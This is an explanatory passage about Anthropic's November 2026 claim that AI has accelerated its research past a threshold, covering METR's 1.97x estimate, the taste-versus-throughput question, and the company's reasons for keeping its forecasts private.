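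On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. In the system card for its newest model, Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, the company said it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where research is heading.

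The figures behind the decision were close to the threshold. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unredacted version. METR thought the company could plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Some of the forecasts for future models remain secret, so outsiders can't check the part of the decision that matters most for a takeoff.

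None of these measures shows whether the acceleration comes from taste or throughput. Staff told METR that AI mainly assists researchers and doesn't yet contribute much by itself. Researchers may therefore still supply most of the taste, while AI lets them run more experiments. That would speed up research even if the AI's own proposals were no better than chance. Alternatively, AI may be suggesting better experiments, and researchers may be counting that as assistance.

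Anthropic probably knows more about this than it has published. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but finds it hard to tell exactly how much. He says the company won't share exactly what is driving the speedup because that information is commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.
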